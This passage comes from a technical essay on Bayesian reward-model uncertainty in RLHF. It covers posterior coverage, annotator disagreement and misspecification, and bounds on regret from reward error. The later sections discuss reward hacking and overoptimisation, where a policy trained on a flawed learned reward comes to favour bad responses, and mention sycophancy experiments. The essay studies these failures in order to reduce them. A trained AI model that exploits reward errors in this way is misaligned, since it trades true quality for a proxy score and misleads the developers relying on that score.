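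Neural networks trained on the same data can settle on different solutions, so an ensemble's spread need not collapse this way. The spread then depends on the optimiser and the starting weights, and contraction theory does not relate it to the posterior's spread. Dropout has the opposite risk, because its masks can keep producing different scores no matter how many labels are added.

### What the experiments measured

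*RewardUQ* trained four methods (the two ensembles, dropout and a Laplace head) on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. All tests used RewardBench, a standard benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known.

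The comparison measured accuracy and calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The Laplace head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on the smallest dataset. The choice and size of the base model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better on the Skywork models. This makes sense for the Laplace head, which needs features in which the reward is close to linear.

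The ranking of the methods depends on a score that combines accuracy with confidence. A prediction is confident if the error bars of the two responses do not overlap. If a is the accuracy, and c and f are the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct, and confident and wrong, the score is

$$\frac{c}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

This score can favour a model with no error bars. Suppose a model is 80% accurate and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. It scores 0.37. Shrinking its error bars to zero makes every prediction confident and raises the score to 0.40. *RewardUQ* limits this effect by screening for calibration before it chooses each method's settings.

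The calibration test for error bars groups predictions by their upper bound and checks whether the average frequency in each group exceeds that bound. For the two base models studied most closely in the paper, the average excess was below 0.01. However, bounds of 0 and 1 would pass this test perfectly. An upper bound of 70% would also pass for a group where half the pairs have a true probability of 90% and the other half 40%, even though the bound is too low for the first half.

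The bars also differ in confidence level. *RewardUQ* draws them at two standard deviations for dropout and the ensemble of small networks, but at half a standard deviation for the Laplace head. For a normal distribution, these ranges contain about 95% and 38% of the mass.

Cercola and colleagues measured accuracy only. Their system uses the Laplace posterior to choose which responses to compare. They tested it on a 70-million-parameter model, with another reward model, PairRM, in place of human annotators. With 1,400 labels, the best of five settings averaged 59.7% accuracy over three runs, against 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs. With 3,500 labels, a single run reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random pairs. The accuracy for random pairs was lower with more labels, which suggests that the results are noisy. In the best setting of the larger experiment, the system chose the second response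 by its predicted score alone, without using its uncertainty. These results are some evidence that the posterior helps to select comparisons, but they don't show that its error bars have the right width.

Duan and colleagues measured accuracy and resistance to overoptimisation, which occurs when selecting for a learned reward lowers true quality. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% for an ordinary reward model to 72.5%. An ensemble of three models reached 65.2%. On a test set where the worse responses are deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

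They then had each reward model pick the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the choices with a separate reward model. Their model's choices scored higher, while the ordinary model showed signs of overoptimisation as the number of responses grew.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the Bayesian part. Weakening the KL penalty tenfold left RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, and the new model was trained at five times the baselines' learning rate. The non-negative factors may account for much of the gain. Duan and colleagues do not test calibration or coverage.

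### Contraction without coverage

Computing the exact posterior would not guarantee correct error bars either. Freedman (1999) notes in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters* that Bayesian regions have good coverage in smooth models with finitely many parameters, but may not have it even in the simplest infinite-dimensional models.

One such model has an unknown sequence θ₁, θ₂, …, which we can think of as the coefficients of a function on finer and finer waves. The analyst observes

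$$X_i = \theta_i + \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt n}, \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots,$$

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Let the prior make θᵢ normal with mean zero and variance i^(−1−2α), so that α is roughly the number of derivatives the analyst expects. In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013) give the posterior of each coefficient, which here is normal with

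$$\text{mean } \frac{n X_i}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{1}{i^{1+2\alpha}+n}.$$

The posterior mean keeps most of the signal in the first N = n^(1/(1+2α)) coefficients and shrinks later ones towards zero. Suppose the true coefficients satisfy θᵢ² = i^(−1−2β), with β < 1 + 2α. The shrinkage causes a squared bias of order N^(−2β). The posterior's squared spread is of order N/n, because about N coefficients each have a variance of about 1/n. Hence

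$$\text{bias} \approx n^{-\beta/(1+2\alpha)}, \qquad \text{spread} \approx n^{-\alpha/(1+2\alpha)}.$$

If the prior is smoother than the truth, the bias shrinks more slowly than the spread. With prior smoothness α = 2, true smoothness β = 1 and constants ignored, 100,000 observations give a bias of 0.1 and a spread of 0.01. More data reduces both, so the posterior is consistent, but the bias grows relative to the spread, so coverage tends to zero.

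Coverage can fail even at the best possible rate. Let α = β = 1 and θᵢ² = M i^(−3). Evaluating the sums for large n gives

$$\frac{\text{squared distance from posterior mean to truth}}{\text{squared radius of the 95\% ball}} \approx \frac{2+M}{3}.$$

Both distances are sums of many small terms, so for large n this ratio barely changes between datasets. The 95% ball almost always misses the truth if M exceeds 1 and almost always contains it if M is below 1. For M = 4, the true coefficients are twice the prior's standard deviations, and the truth is 1.4 radii from the centre. The posterior still contracts at n^(−1/3), the best rate for this class of functions.

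When the truth is drawn from the prior, M equals 1 on average, the borderline case. Coverage then averages exactly 95% over the prior, but it is not 95% for each individual truth. In 1993, Dennis Cox proved for a closely related regression model that, for almost every truth drawn from the prior, coverage falls below any positive level at infinitely many sample sizes.

### When coverage returns

One remedy is to use a prior that is rougher than the truth. With β = 1 and α = ½, the bias after 100,000 observations is about 0.003 and the spread about 0.056, so the regions cover the truth. They are also wider than necessary, since the best rate gives 0.022. According to *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016), a prior only slightly rougher than the truth gives good coverage with regions of nearly the best size. But the analyst has to know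 how smooth the truth is to choose such a prior.

Estimating the smoothness α from the data does not fully solve the problem. Szabó and colleagues choose α by maximising the marginal likelihood, a common way to set the length scale of a Gaussian process. The resulting posterior contracts at a near-optimal rate for every smoothness. But they also construct true functions with long runs of zero coefficients, and for these functions coverage tends to zero along a sequence of sample sizes. When the data can resolve the coefficients only up to the end of such a run, the function looks smoother than it is, and the credible region is too small. A reward function could look too smooth in the same way if annotators care about fine distinctions but there are too few comparisons to reveal them.

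Szabó and colleagues restore coverage by excluding these truths. Their "polished tail" condition requires, for some constants L₀ and ρ and all large N,

$$\sum_{i \ge N} \theta_i^2 \le L_0 \sum_{i=N}^{\rho N} \theta_i^2,$$

so the coefficients just beyond any cutoff must indicate how much signal remains after them. Under this condition, enlarging the region by a sufficiently large constant factor gives good coverage. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) also describes enlargement as a general approach. In the example with M = 4, any factor above 1.42 works for large n, but choosing one requires an upper limit on M. The excluded truths are rare in several senses, including under the priors themselves, but the data cannot rule them out.

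Coverage is easier to obtain for broad averages. Szabó and colleagues explain that the posterior of a sufficiently smooth summary of the function can have a normal limit with negligible bias. An interval for the average reward difference between short and long responses over many prompts may therefore be accurate even if the region for the whole reward function is not.

These theorems assume normal noise, so they do not give coverage figures for Bradley-Terry labels. A developer can instead estimate coverage by choosing a reward function, simulating many sets of labels from it, repeating the whole fitting procedure on each set, and counting how often the intervals contain the true reward differences. The chosen function should include finer detail than the prior makes likely, because a simulation with only smooth rewards would not reveal the failures described above.

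## Human choices that no single reward function explains

Simulated labels of this kind come from a reward function, so they test a posterior only when the Bradley-Terry model is true. The contraction theorem needs nearly the same assumption. The true choice probabilities may lie outside the model, but the prior must put positive mass on reward functions that come arbitrarily close to them in KL divergence. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications*, note that a misspecified model can still have a minimum divergence of zero. For example, a prior on smooth functions can approximate a reward function with a kink. But disagreement among annotators can keep the minimum divergence above zero, whatever reward functions the prior includes.

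### Two groups of annotators

Suppose every prompt comes with three responses. A is clear and accurate, B is accurate but unclear, and C is neither. Half the annotators care only about clarity, so their reward gaps are A − B = 4 and B − C = 0. The other half care only about accuracy, so their reward gaps are A − B = 0 and B − C = 4. Each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and each label comes from an annotator picked at random.

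| Choice | Clarity group | Accuracy group | Pooled | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| B over C | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.933 |

Under a single reward function, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the pooled data, the first two are 1.05 each and the third is 4, so no single reward function produces them. Sun and colleagues' derivation allows annotators to differ, but only if the differences between their personal biases follow a logistic distribution, which they do not when the annotators form two separate groups.

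If Q produces the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward function has two equal gaps of a = 1.32, the solution to σ(a) + σ(2a) = 0.741 + 0.982. The KL divergence of this fit from the true distribution is 0.013 per label. After 30,000 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation of the probability that A beats C is about 0.0016. The true probability is 30 standard deviations from the posterior mean, and collecting more labels reduces the standard deviation without reducing this error.

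The September 2026 proposition in *The Missing Coefficients* covers this case. Its proof needs no entropy condition. The log-loss is convex in the weights divided by the temperature, so the sphere argument for a fixed list of items also applies to spheres centered on the best fit.

In that paper's notation, which uses a temperature and weights that sum to 1, the posterior converges to weights of ½ on clarity and ½ on accuracy, with a temperature of 0.38. Each annotator actually puts a weight of 1 on one feature and has a temperature of 0.25. The posterior therefore represents a divided population as a uniform one whose members choose less consistently.

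### Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem

For models with infinitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, adapt the theorem of Ghosal and colleagues. Let p\* be the density in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true density p₀. Assume that this divergence is finite, and that the ratio p/p\* has a finite expected value under p₀ for every p in the model. The prior-mass condition now concerns a neighbourhood of p\*:

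$$\Pi\Big(p : \int p_0 \log\frac{p^*}{p} \le \epsilon_n^2,\ \int p_0\Big(\log\frac{p}{p^*}\Big)^2 \le \epsilon_n^2\Big) \ge e^{-L\,n\epsilon_n^2}$$

for some constant L > 0. The entropy condition is

$$\log N_t(\epsilon) \le n\epsilon_n^2 \quad \text{for every } \epsilon > \epsilon_n.$$

Here N_t(ε) is the smallest number of convex sets that cover all densities in the model at a distance between ε and 2ε from p\*, where every density p in each set must satisfy

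$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}\; -\log \int p_0\Big(\frac{p}{p^*}\Big)^{\alpha} \ge \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}.$$

Under these conditions, the posterior probability of densities at a distance of at least Mε_n from p\* tends to zero for every sufficiently large M. The distance need not be the Hellinger distance. If p₀ belongs to the model, then p\* = p₀ and the result refines the 2000 theorem.

The new kind of cover is necessary because the proof divides every likelihood by that of p\* instead of p₀. The original proof relies on the likelihood ratio p/p₀ having an expected value of at most 1 under the truth, but the expected value of p/p\* can be larger. When p is the clarity group's own reward function, its expected ratio to the best fit is 1.022 per label, which grows to about 3 billion over 1,000 labels. A few very unusual datasets account for this large average. The typical ratio after 1,000 labels is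 around e^(−188), because this function fits the pooled labels badly.

The tests must exclude those datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore test p₀ against the reweighted function p₀·p/p\*, whose total mass may exceed 1. The displayed inequality guarantees that such a test has exponentially small errors. For the clarity group's reward function, the power α = ½ gives an expected value of 0.969 per label, so the test errors are at most 0.969^n. A small enough α works for any single p with a larger divergence than p\*, but finding powers that work for whole sets of densities at once is harder.

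### Two kinds of convexity

A convex set of densities makes this much easier. The closest density is then unique if it exists, and the expected ratio p/p\* never exceeds 1. Ordinary entropy is also enough, provided the analyst measures distance by

$$d^2(p_1,p_2) = \frac14\int\big(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\big)^2\,\frac{p_0}{p^*}.$$

The set of Bradley-Terry models is not convex in this sense, because the pooled population is the average of two Bradley-Terry models but is not a Bradley-Terry model itself.

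A convex set of reward differences can be enough instead. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a result of this kind for regression with bounded functions and a possibly wrong error distribution. Their proof for Laplace errors relies on the log-likelihood changing by no more than the function does, and on the expected loss curving upwards. Both conditions hold for Bradley-Terry labels when rewards are bounded, so the argument should carry over and give contraction around the best fit in L2(Q), although Kleijn and van der Vaart do not treat this case. Linear rewards with weights in a ball form a convex set, but neural networks with a fixed architecture generally do not.

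In their regression results, a wrong error distribution often does no harm. A posterior that assumes normal errors can still converge to the true regression function when the true errors have mean zero and thin tails. Binary labels lack this robustness because the choice probability determines a label's whole distribution.

Without convexity, several densities can be equally close to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that if there are finitely many closest densities, the posterior concentrates near the set of them. Suppose the prior allows a reward for clarity or a reward for accuracy, but not both. In the example, the two best fits are equally good, and each has a gap of 1.83 on its permitted feature. After 30,000 comparisons, the log of the posterior odds between them has a standard deviation of about 110 across datasets. The analyst would almost always see a posterior probability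 near 1 that annotators care about one particular feature, but which feature would depend on chance.

### Stricter conditions on the prior

Misspecification also makes the sieve condition harder to satisfy. For consistency at a fixed radius, Barron and colleagues allow the prior mass outside the sieve to be of order e^(−βn) for any β > 0. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, who build on a general theorem by Cosma Shalizi, require β to be more than twice the minimum KL divergence. In the two-group example, β would have to exceed 0.026. The threshold is stricter partly because the denominator of Bayes' rule now shrinks exponentially relative to the likelihood of the truth, so a bound with a small β may not be enough.

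Walker's condition, which avoids a sieve, is also stricter when the model is misspecified. In a well-specified model, the sum of Π(A_j)^α over small balls need only be finite for one α between 0 and 1. De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, require a finite sum for every α below ½, using smaller balls as α decreases. The posterior then accumulates on the set of closest densities, if that set is not empty.

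The earlier prior with K cells and random signs shows the difference. If the probability of K cells is proportional to a^K, the sum is finite at α = ½ when a < ½, but at α = ¼ only when a is below about ⅛. No a works for every α, but probabilities that fall like K^(−K) work for all of them. De Blasi and Walker recommend choosing priors under the stricter condition because an analyst doesn't know whether the model is misspecified.

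### When the posterior misses the best fit

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) uses simulations to show what can happen when such conditions fail. The simulations used linear models with up to 50 predictors, of which only four mattered. The models assumed constant noise, but half the data points lay exactly at the origin and had no noise. The model contained both the true regression function and a best-fitting distribution with the correct coefficients.

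The posterior nevertheless favoured models with many irrelevant predictors, and its predictions had large squared errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 available predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many. They present this as strong experimental evidence rather than a proof, and cite a proof for a related but more artificial classification problem.

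Their explanation is that averaging over the posterior can produce a distribution outside the model that is closer to the truth than p\* is. Bad distributions can then keep their posterior mass because they predict well together. They call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 data points, the average had outperformed the best single distribution by so much that the event had probability below e^(−30) under the model and prior.

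The same thing can happen with comparisons. For example, take the earlier prior with a smooth and a rough half, but give each prompt responses of types A, B and C. The smooth half now has the same two gaps for every prompt, with a positive density for all values of the gaps. The rough half keeps its 1/K² weights on the number of cells, but the coin toss in each cell now determines whether the cell gets the clarity group's reward or the accuracy group's.

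As before, the two options average to the truth in a cell with a single comparison. Relative to the true likelihood, the evidence for the rough half therefore falls only like 1/n², while the likelihood of the best constant gaps falls like e^(−0.013n). With 10,000 comparisons, the logarithms are about −20 and −132. The posterior moves to the rough half, where every function has a divergence of 0.20 from the truth, about 15 times that of the best fit. A positive prior density around the best gaps does not prevent this here, though it would if a single reward function were correct for all prompts.

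### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η below 1. They show that, in their setting, it equals an ordinary posterior for a different model, made up of the functions

$$p_0\cdot\Big(\frac{p}{p^*}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

Setting p = p\* gives p₀, so this model contains the truth. If η is small enough, every function in the model has total mass at most 1, and results such as the 2000 theorem apply. Convergence is slower by a constant factor of about 1/η.

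With the power η = ½ in the comparison illustration, each label multiplies the expected evidence for every rough function by 0.969 relative to the best fit. After 10,000 labels, the factor is e^(−313), so the posterior returns to the constant gaps, but it still converges to gaps of 1.32 because the power does not change which density is closest.

The choice between the ordinary and powered posteriors depends on what the analyst wants. The ordinary posterior averages over the two groups' rewards and predicts all three pooled probabilities correctly. Its spread represents disagreement among annotators, not uncertainty about a shared reward. The powered posterior gives a single, stable reward function, but predicts probabilities of 0.789 and 0.933 where the true values are 0.741 and 0.982.

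The largest safe η depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a grid of values and picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},\,\eta)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

This is the average loss of single draws from the posterior, each predicting the next observation. Maximising the marginal likelihood would instead score the averaged prediction, which hypercompression makes look good. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments with a wrong model, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes, but with a correct model it did slightly worse. They acknowledge in their supplementary material that misspecification can cause problems that this method does not fix.

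### A larger model

A larger model could account for disagreement between annotators by giving each one a separate reward function. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences also drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, combine many qualities into one number, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. Lambert does not measure how common these problems are, so the resulting error has to be estimated for each dataset.

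Giving each group its own reward function lets the model match both groups' choice probabilities, but it increases the entropy. If m annotators have unrelated reward functions, their entropies add. In the earlier example with 512 features and 100,000 comparisons, a shared linear reward had an error of order 0.07. If 1,000 annotators each have their own weights and label 100 comparisons, the error is of order √(512/100), or about 2.3, which is too large to be useful.

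Sharing structure between people reduces this burden. *The Missing Coefficients* estimates only 16 to 29 weights per persona, each applied to a reward that all personas share. With 100 comparisons per persona, judges simulating the personas preferred the personalised models to an equally weighted one in 64% to 92% of decided cases, depending on the task. In six pairs of simulated personas, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own feedback. The paper also reports coverage of about 89% for its nominal 90% intervals, but it simulated the labels for this test from its own model and prior, so the result doesn't test coverage under misspecification.

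An analyst who doesn't record who gave each label also can't distinguish between populations that produce the same pooled probabilities. Suppose 40% of annotators have gaps of 4.3 and −0.3, another 40% have −0.3 and 4.3, and the remaining 20% have 2 and 2. The pooled probabilities are again 0.741, 0.741 and 0.982. However many one-off labels the analyst collects, the posterior odds between this population and the original two groups stay equal to the prior odds.

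Repeated answers from the same person add information. If each annotator judges two equivalent A–B pairs, the probability of choosing A both times is 0.607 in the original population, 0.617 in the alternative one, and 0.549 if everyone shares one reward function. Separating the original population from the shared-reward case by two standard errors takes about 300 annotators, while separating the two mixed populations takes about 10,000.

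The analyst could instead drop reward functions and model the pooled choices directly. A general preference function g(x, y, y') gives the log-odds of y over y'. It must change sign when the responses swap places, but it need not be a difference of two scores, so it can represent cycles. Cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with a reward gap of 4 between neighbours. Annotators then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 65% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best single reward function gives all three responses the same score.

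The pooled choice probabilities determine a general preference function on the comparisons that Q produces, so posterior consistency is possible again. But the unknown is now a function of both responses. If each response has ten features and the unknown function has two derivatives, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10¹² comparisons instead of 10⁷, ignoring constants. For a list of 15 items, the number of unknowns rises from 14 to 105. A language model also no longer has a score to maximise, and in a cycle every response loses to another one.

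### Finding misspecification in the data

A narrow posterior is no evidence that the model is right, so the analyst needs other checks. The most direct one is to collect many labels for the same three pairs and test whether the log-odds are additive. In the two-group example, 300 labels per pair would put the discrepancy at about four standard errors. The analyst would usually have to collect these labels deliberately, because most responses in ordinary preference datasets appear in only one comparison.

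Checking calibration on held-out comparisons takes less work. With the two groups, pairs predicted at 93% would have an observed frequency of 98%, and pairs predicted at 79% would have one of 74%. For the cycle, however, the best reward function predicts 50% for every pair, and the observed frequency is also 50% if the responses appear in random order, so a calibration check would not detect the problem. Repeated labels on one pair would reveal the true split of 65 to 35.

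An analyst can also fit a general preference function to the training data and compare its held-out log-likelihood with the reward model's. In the two-group example, a perfect general function would gain 0.013 per label, or 13 over 1,000 labels. If the fitted reward function were exactly right, an alternative fixed in advance would gain that much with probability at most e^(−13). Some of the gain could come from estimation error in the reward model, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.0026 per label with 512 features and 100,000 training labels. None of these checks on pooled labels can show that annotators agree, because a population with logistic differences in taste satisfies the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

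## From accurate choice probabilities to good decisions

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the prior satisfies every condition, and the analyst computes the exact posterior. The posterior then contracts around the true choice probabilities, in a distance averaged over the comparison distribution Q. But decisions depend on rewards as well as choice probabilities, and on the responses a policy will produce rather than those annotators saw. Small errors can become large in going from choice probabilities to rewards, or from the annotators' responses to the policy's.

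### Near-unanimous choices

Reward gaps of 6 and 12 give choice probabilities of 99.75% and 99.9994%. The squared Hellinger distance between the two choice distributions is only about 0.002, so a fairly concentrated posterior can still include both gaps. If 1,000 annotators all pick the better response, the likelihood of a gap of 12 is about 12 times that of a gap of 6. But increasing the gap beyond 12 raises the likelihood by at most about 0.6%, so above 12 the posterior has almost the same shape as the prior.

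Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, express this loss as

$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in choice probability}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})}.$$

The slope σ' is 0.25 at a reward gap of zero and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. An error of 0.001 in the choice probability therefore corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 at a gap of zero and 0.4 at a gap of 6. If the true gap is 12, the same error is compatible with any gap above 6.9.

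This matters when a policy has to weigh a large gain against a risk, but not when it only has to pick the better of two responses. Suppose a standard medical answer is worth 6 more than a refusal. A specialised answer is worth either 6 or 12 more than a refusal, but the system can produce it only 60% of the time and otherwise refuses. Attempting the specialised answer is then worth 3.6 or 7.2 more than a refusal on average, so it is better than giving the standard answer only if the gap is 12. Annotators who compare each answer only with a refusal will hardly ever reveal which gap is correct.

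Better-matched comparisons solve much of this problem. Estimating a reward gap of 12 between two responses with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 650,000 labels if they are compared directly. With five intermediate responses spaced 2 apart, it takes about 1,400 labels in total. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in an algorithm that collects comparisons during training. It periodically replaces the policy that generates the second response with a better one, so that the comparisons don't become one-sided. The bound on the number of comparisons it needs grows polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially.

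### Responses that Q rarely produces

Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, so a set of comparisons with Q-probability 10⁻⁶ adds at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the average. The rewards in that set can therefore be arbitrarily wrong while the overall Hellinger distance is only 0.0014. In the example with 512 features, under the normal approximation, the typical distance falls to that level only after about 130 million comparisons. A dataset of one million comparisons has a 37% chance of including none from that set.

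A linear reward can still be accurate on rare responses, because common comparisons determine the weights it applies to them. Under a more flexible prior, the posterior over their rewards mostly reflects the prior.

Training can make these responses common. Developers usually maximise the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, where β is now the penalty coefficient rather than a smoothness. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the optimal policy for a reward function r:

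$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

If the rewards for a prompt span a range R, this policy can make a response at most e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. For a range of 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Li and Yan cite values of about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best β for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences.

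*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which a learned reward with a small average error can lead to a bad policy. Good responses have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the learned reward overrates the bad ones. Suppose it gives bad responses +1 and good ones 0, and the reference policy produces a bad response once in a million times. The learned reward then has a root mean squared error of 0.002, and the Hellinger error in choice probabilities is 0.0007. Yet with β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a bad response by e²⁰, so the new policy produces one 99.8% of the time.

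### From reward error to regret

We can bound this effect by changing the distribution over which we average the error. Suppose Q draws both responses independently from π_ref, and let w = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the density ratio of a new policy π. The average reward advantage of π over the reference policy is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(x,y)\,g_0(z)\big].$$

If Ĝ(π) is the same quantity for a learned reward difference ĝ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

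$$|\hat G(\pi)-G(\pi)| = \big|\mathbb{E}_Q[w\,(\hat g-g_0)]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]}\;\|\hat g-g_0\|.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a bound of this form for the reward itself. Its first factor is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data. The bound requires χ² to be finite, so the policy can't produce responses that have probability zero in the training distribution.

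The trained policy scores at least as well on the learned objective as the truly optimal policy does, and the learned and true objectives have the same KL penalty. Its regret is therefore at most the error in G for the trained policy plus the error in G for the optimal one.

Since w has an average of 1, the average of w² is at most the largest value of w. A density ratio of up to e²⁰ can therefore multiply the reward error by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in G(π), the error in reward differences would have to be below 0.0000045. In the example with rare bad responses, ‖ĝ − g₀‖ is 0.0028 and the actual multiplier is about 1,000, so the bound is 2.8, close to the true error of 2.0.

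The multiplier is smaller when high-reward responses are common. If a share p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have learned rewards within δ of the highest, the density ratio is at most e^(δ/β)/p. With β = 0.05 and 1% of responses within 0.05 of the highest reward, the ratio is at most 272 and the multiplier at most 16.5. A few overrated responses can weaken this bound, because they raise the highest reward and may leave very few responses close to it.

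Dandapanthula and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the squared error. For a single prompt, let r̂ be the learned reward and r₀ the true one, and let π_t be the optimal policy for the intermediate reward r_t = (1 − t)r̂ + t r₀. The regret equals β times the gap at t = 1 between the convex function

$$A(t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_t/\beta}\big]$$

and its tangent line at t = 0. The second derivative of A is the variance of r̂ − r₀ under π_t, divided by β². Taylor's theorem then gives

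$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\sup_{0\le t\le 1}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_t}(\hat r-r_0) \le \frac{W}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r-r_0),$$

where W is the largest density ratio of any π_t to the reference policy. With W = 272 and β = 0.05, a reward error with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.27, and one of 0.001 gives 0.0027. But W depends on the true reward, so the analyst can't compute it from the learned reward alone.

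### Choosing a better comparison distribution

These bounds compare the policy with the distribution of labelled responses, so developers can also reduce regret by changing that distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits the reward model after reweighting the original comparisons towards the current policy's responses. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

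The paper describes the unweighted fit as inconsistent under the updated policy. The fit would be consistent if the model contained the true reward function and the comparisons determined its parameters, because the same parameters would then be best under both distributions. Under misspecification, the best fit depends on Q. In the example with two groups of annotators, the fitted gaps are 1.32 when all three pairs are equally common, but 1.05 when Q omits the A–C pair.

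Reweighting can't provide information about responses that never appear in the data, and uneven weights increase the variance of the estimates. If the weights average 1 and their squares average 272, then 100,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones.

Another option is to collect new comparisons from the policy as it improves. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) shows that, under a KL penalty, a policy with nearly optimal value also gives reasonable probability to the responses the optimal policy favours. But the guarantee contains a factor that depends on e^(2R/β), so it may be very weak when β is small.

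New comparisons can also miss the responses that matter. Li and Yan study an algorithm that favours responses whose rewards might be high and draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the first comparison omits the best response, the algorithm may favour the other two because their rewards relative to the best one are uncertain. It then keeps comparing them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the policy remains at least ½ below the optimum for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the maximum reward that the algorithm allows. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, this is 243 million rounds.

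Comparing new responses only with those of a fixed, poor policy can also fail, because the new responses nearly always win. Li and Yan instead compare responses from the current policy with those from the previous one, and prove a regret bound that depends polynomially on the model's parameters. Their proof covers a finite list of responses without prompts.

Dandapanthula and colleagues choose responses to label before the final training run. They consider all reward functions within a set distance of the current one and find each response's highest probability under any of the resulting policies. They then sample responses in proportion to these probabilities, which gives more weight to responses that training might make common.

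Suppose that in their simple model there are 100 equally likely bad responses, and each label corrects only the response it concerns. With the numbers above, even after 71 million labels on reference-policy samples, there is a 95% probability that the resulting policy produces bad responses at least 98% of the time. With suitable settings, about 1,500 labels chosen by their method correct all 100 errors with 95% probability. A reward model that generalises from one bad response to another could need fewer labels in either case. The method assumes that the true reward is close enough to the learned one, which they acknowledge usually can't be verified. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, the method reduced reward hacking, but labelling the base model's own samples did not.

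### Regret averaged over the prior

Some guarantees avoid these density ratios by averaging regret over truths drawn from the prior and collecting data with the policies being evaluated. In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the system draws a reward function f_t from the posterior in each round and follows the best policy π_t for it. Let V(f, π) be the expected reward of policy π under f, and let π\* be the best policy for the true function f\*. If f\* comes from the prior, f_t and f\* have the same distribution given the data, so

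$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f^*,\pi^*)-V(f^*,\pi_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(f_t,\pi_t)-V(f^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

The right side contains only π_t, the policy the system runs. The system therefore collects data on the responses where reward errors affect its regret. It doesn't need earlier data on the optimal policy's responses, but it has to run poor policies while it learns.

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) bounds the total regret over T rounds by a multiple of √T. The model must contain the true value function, which gives expected future reward, and must be closed under the one-step value update. The bound also grows with the square root of the log-bracketing number, which measures the model's complexity.

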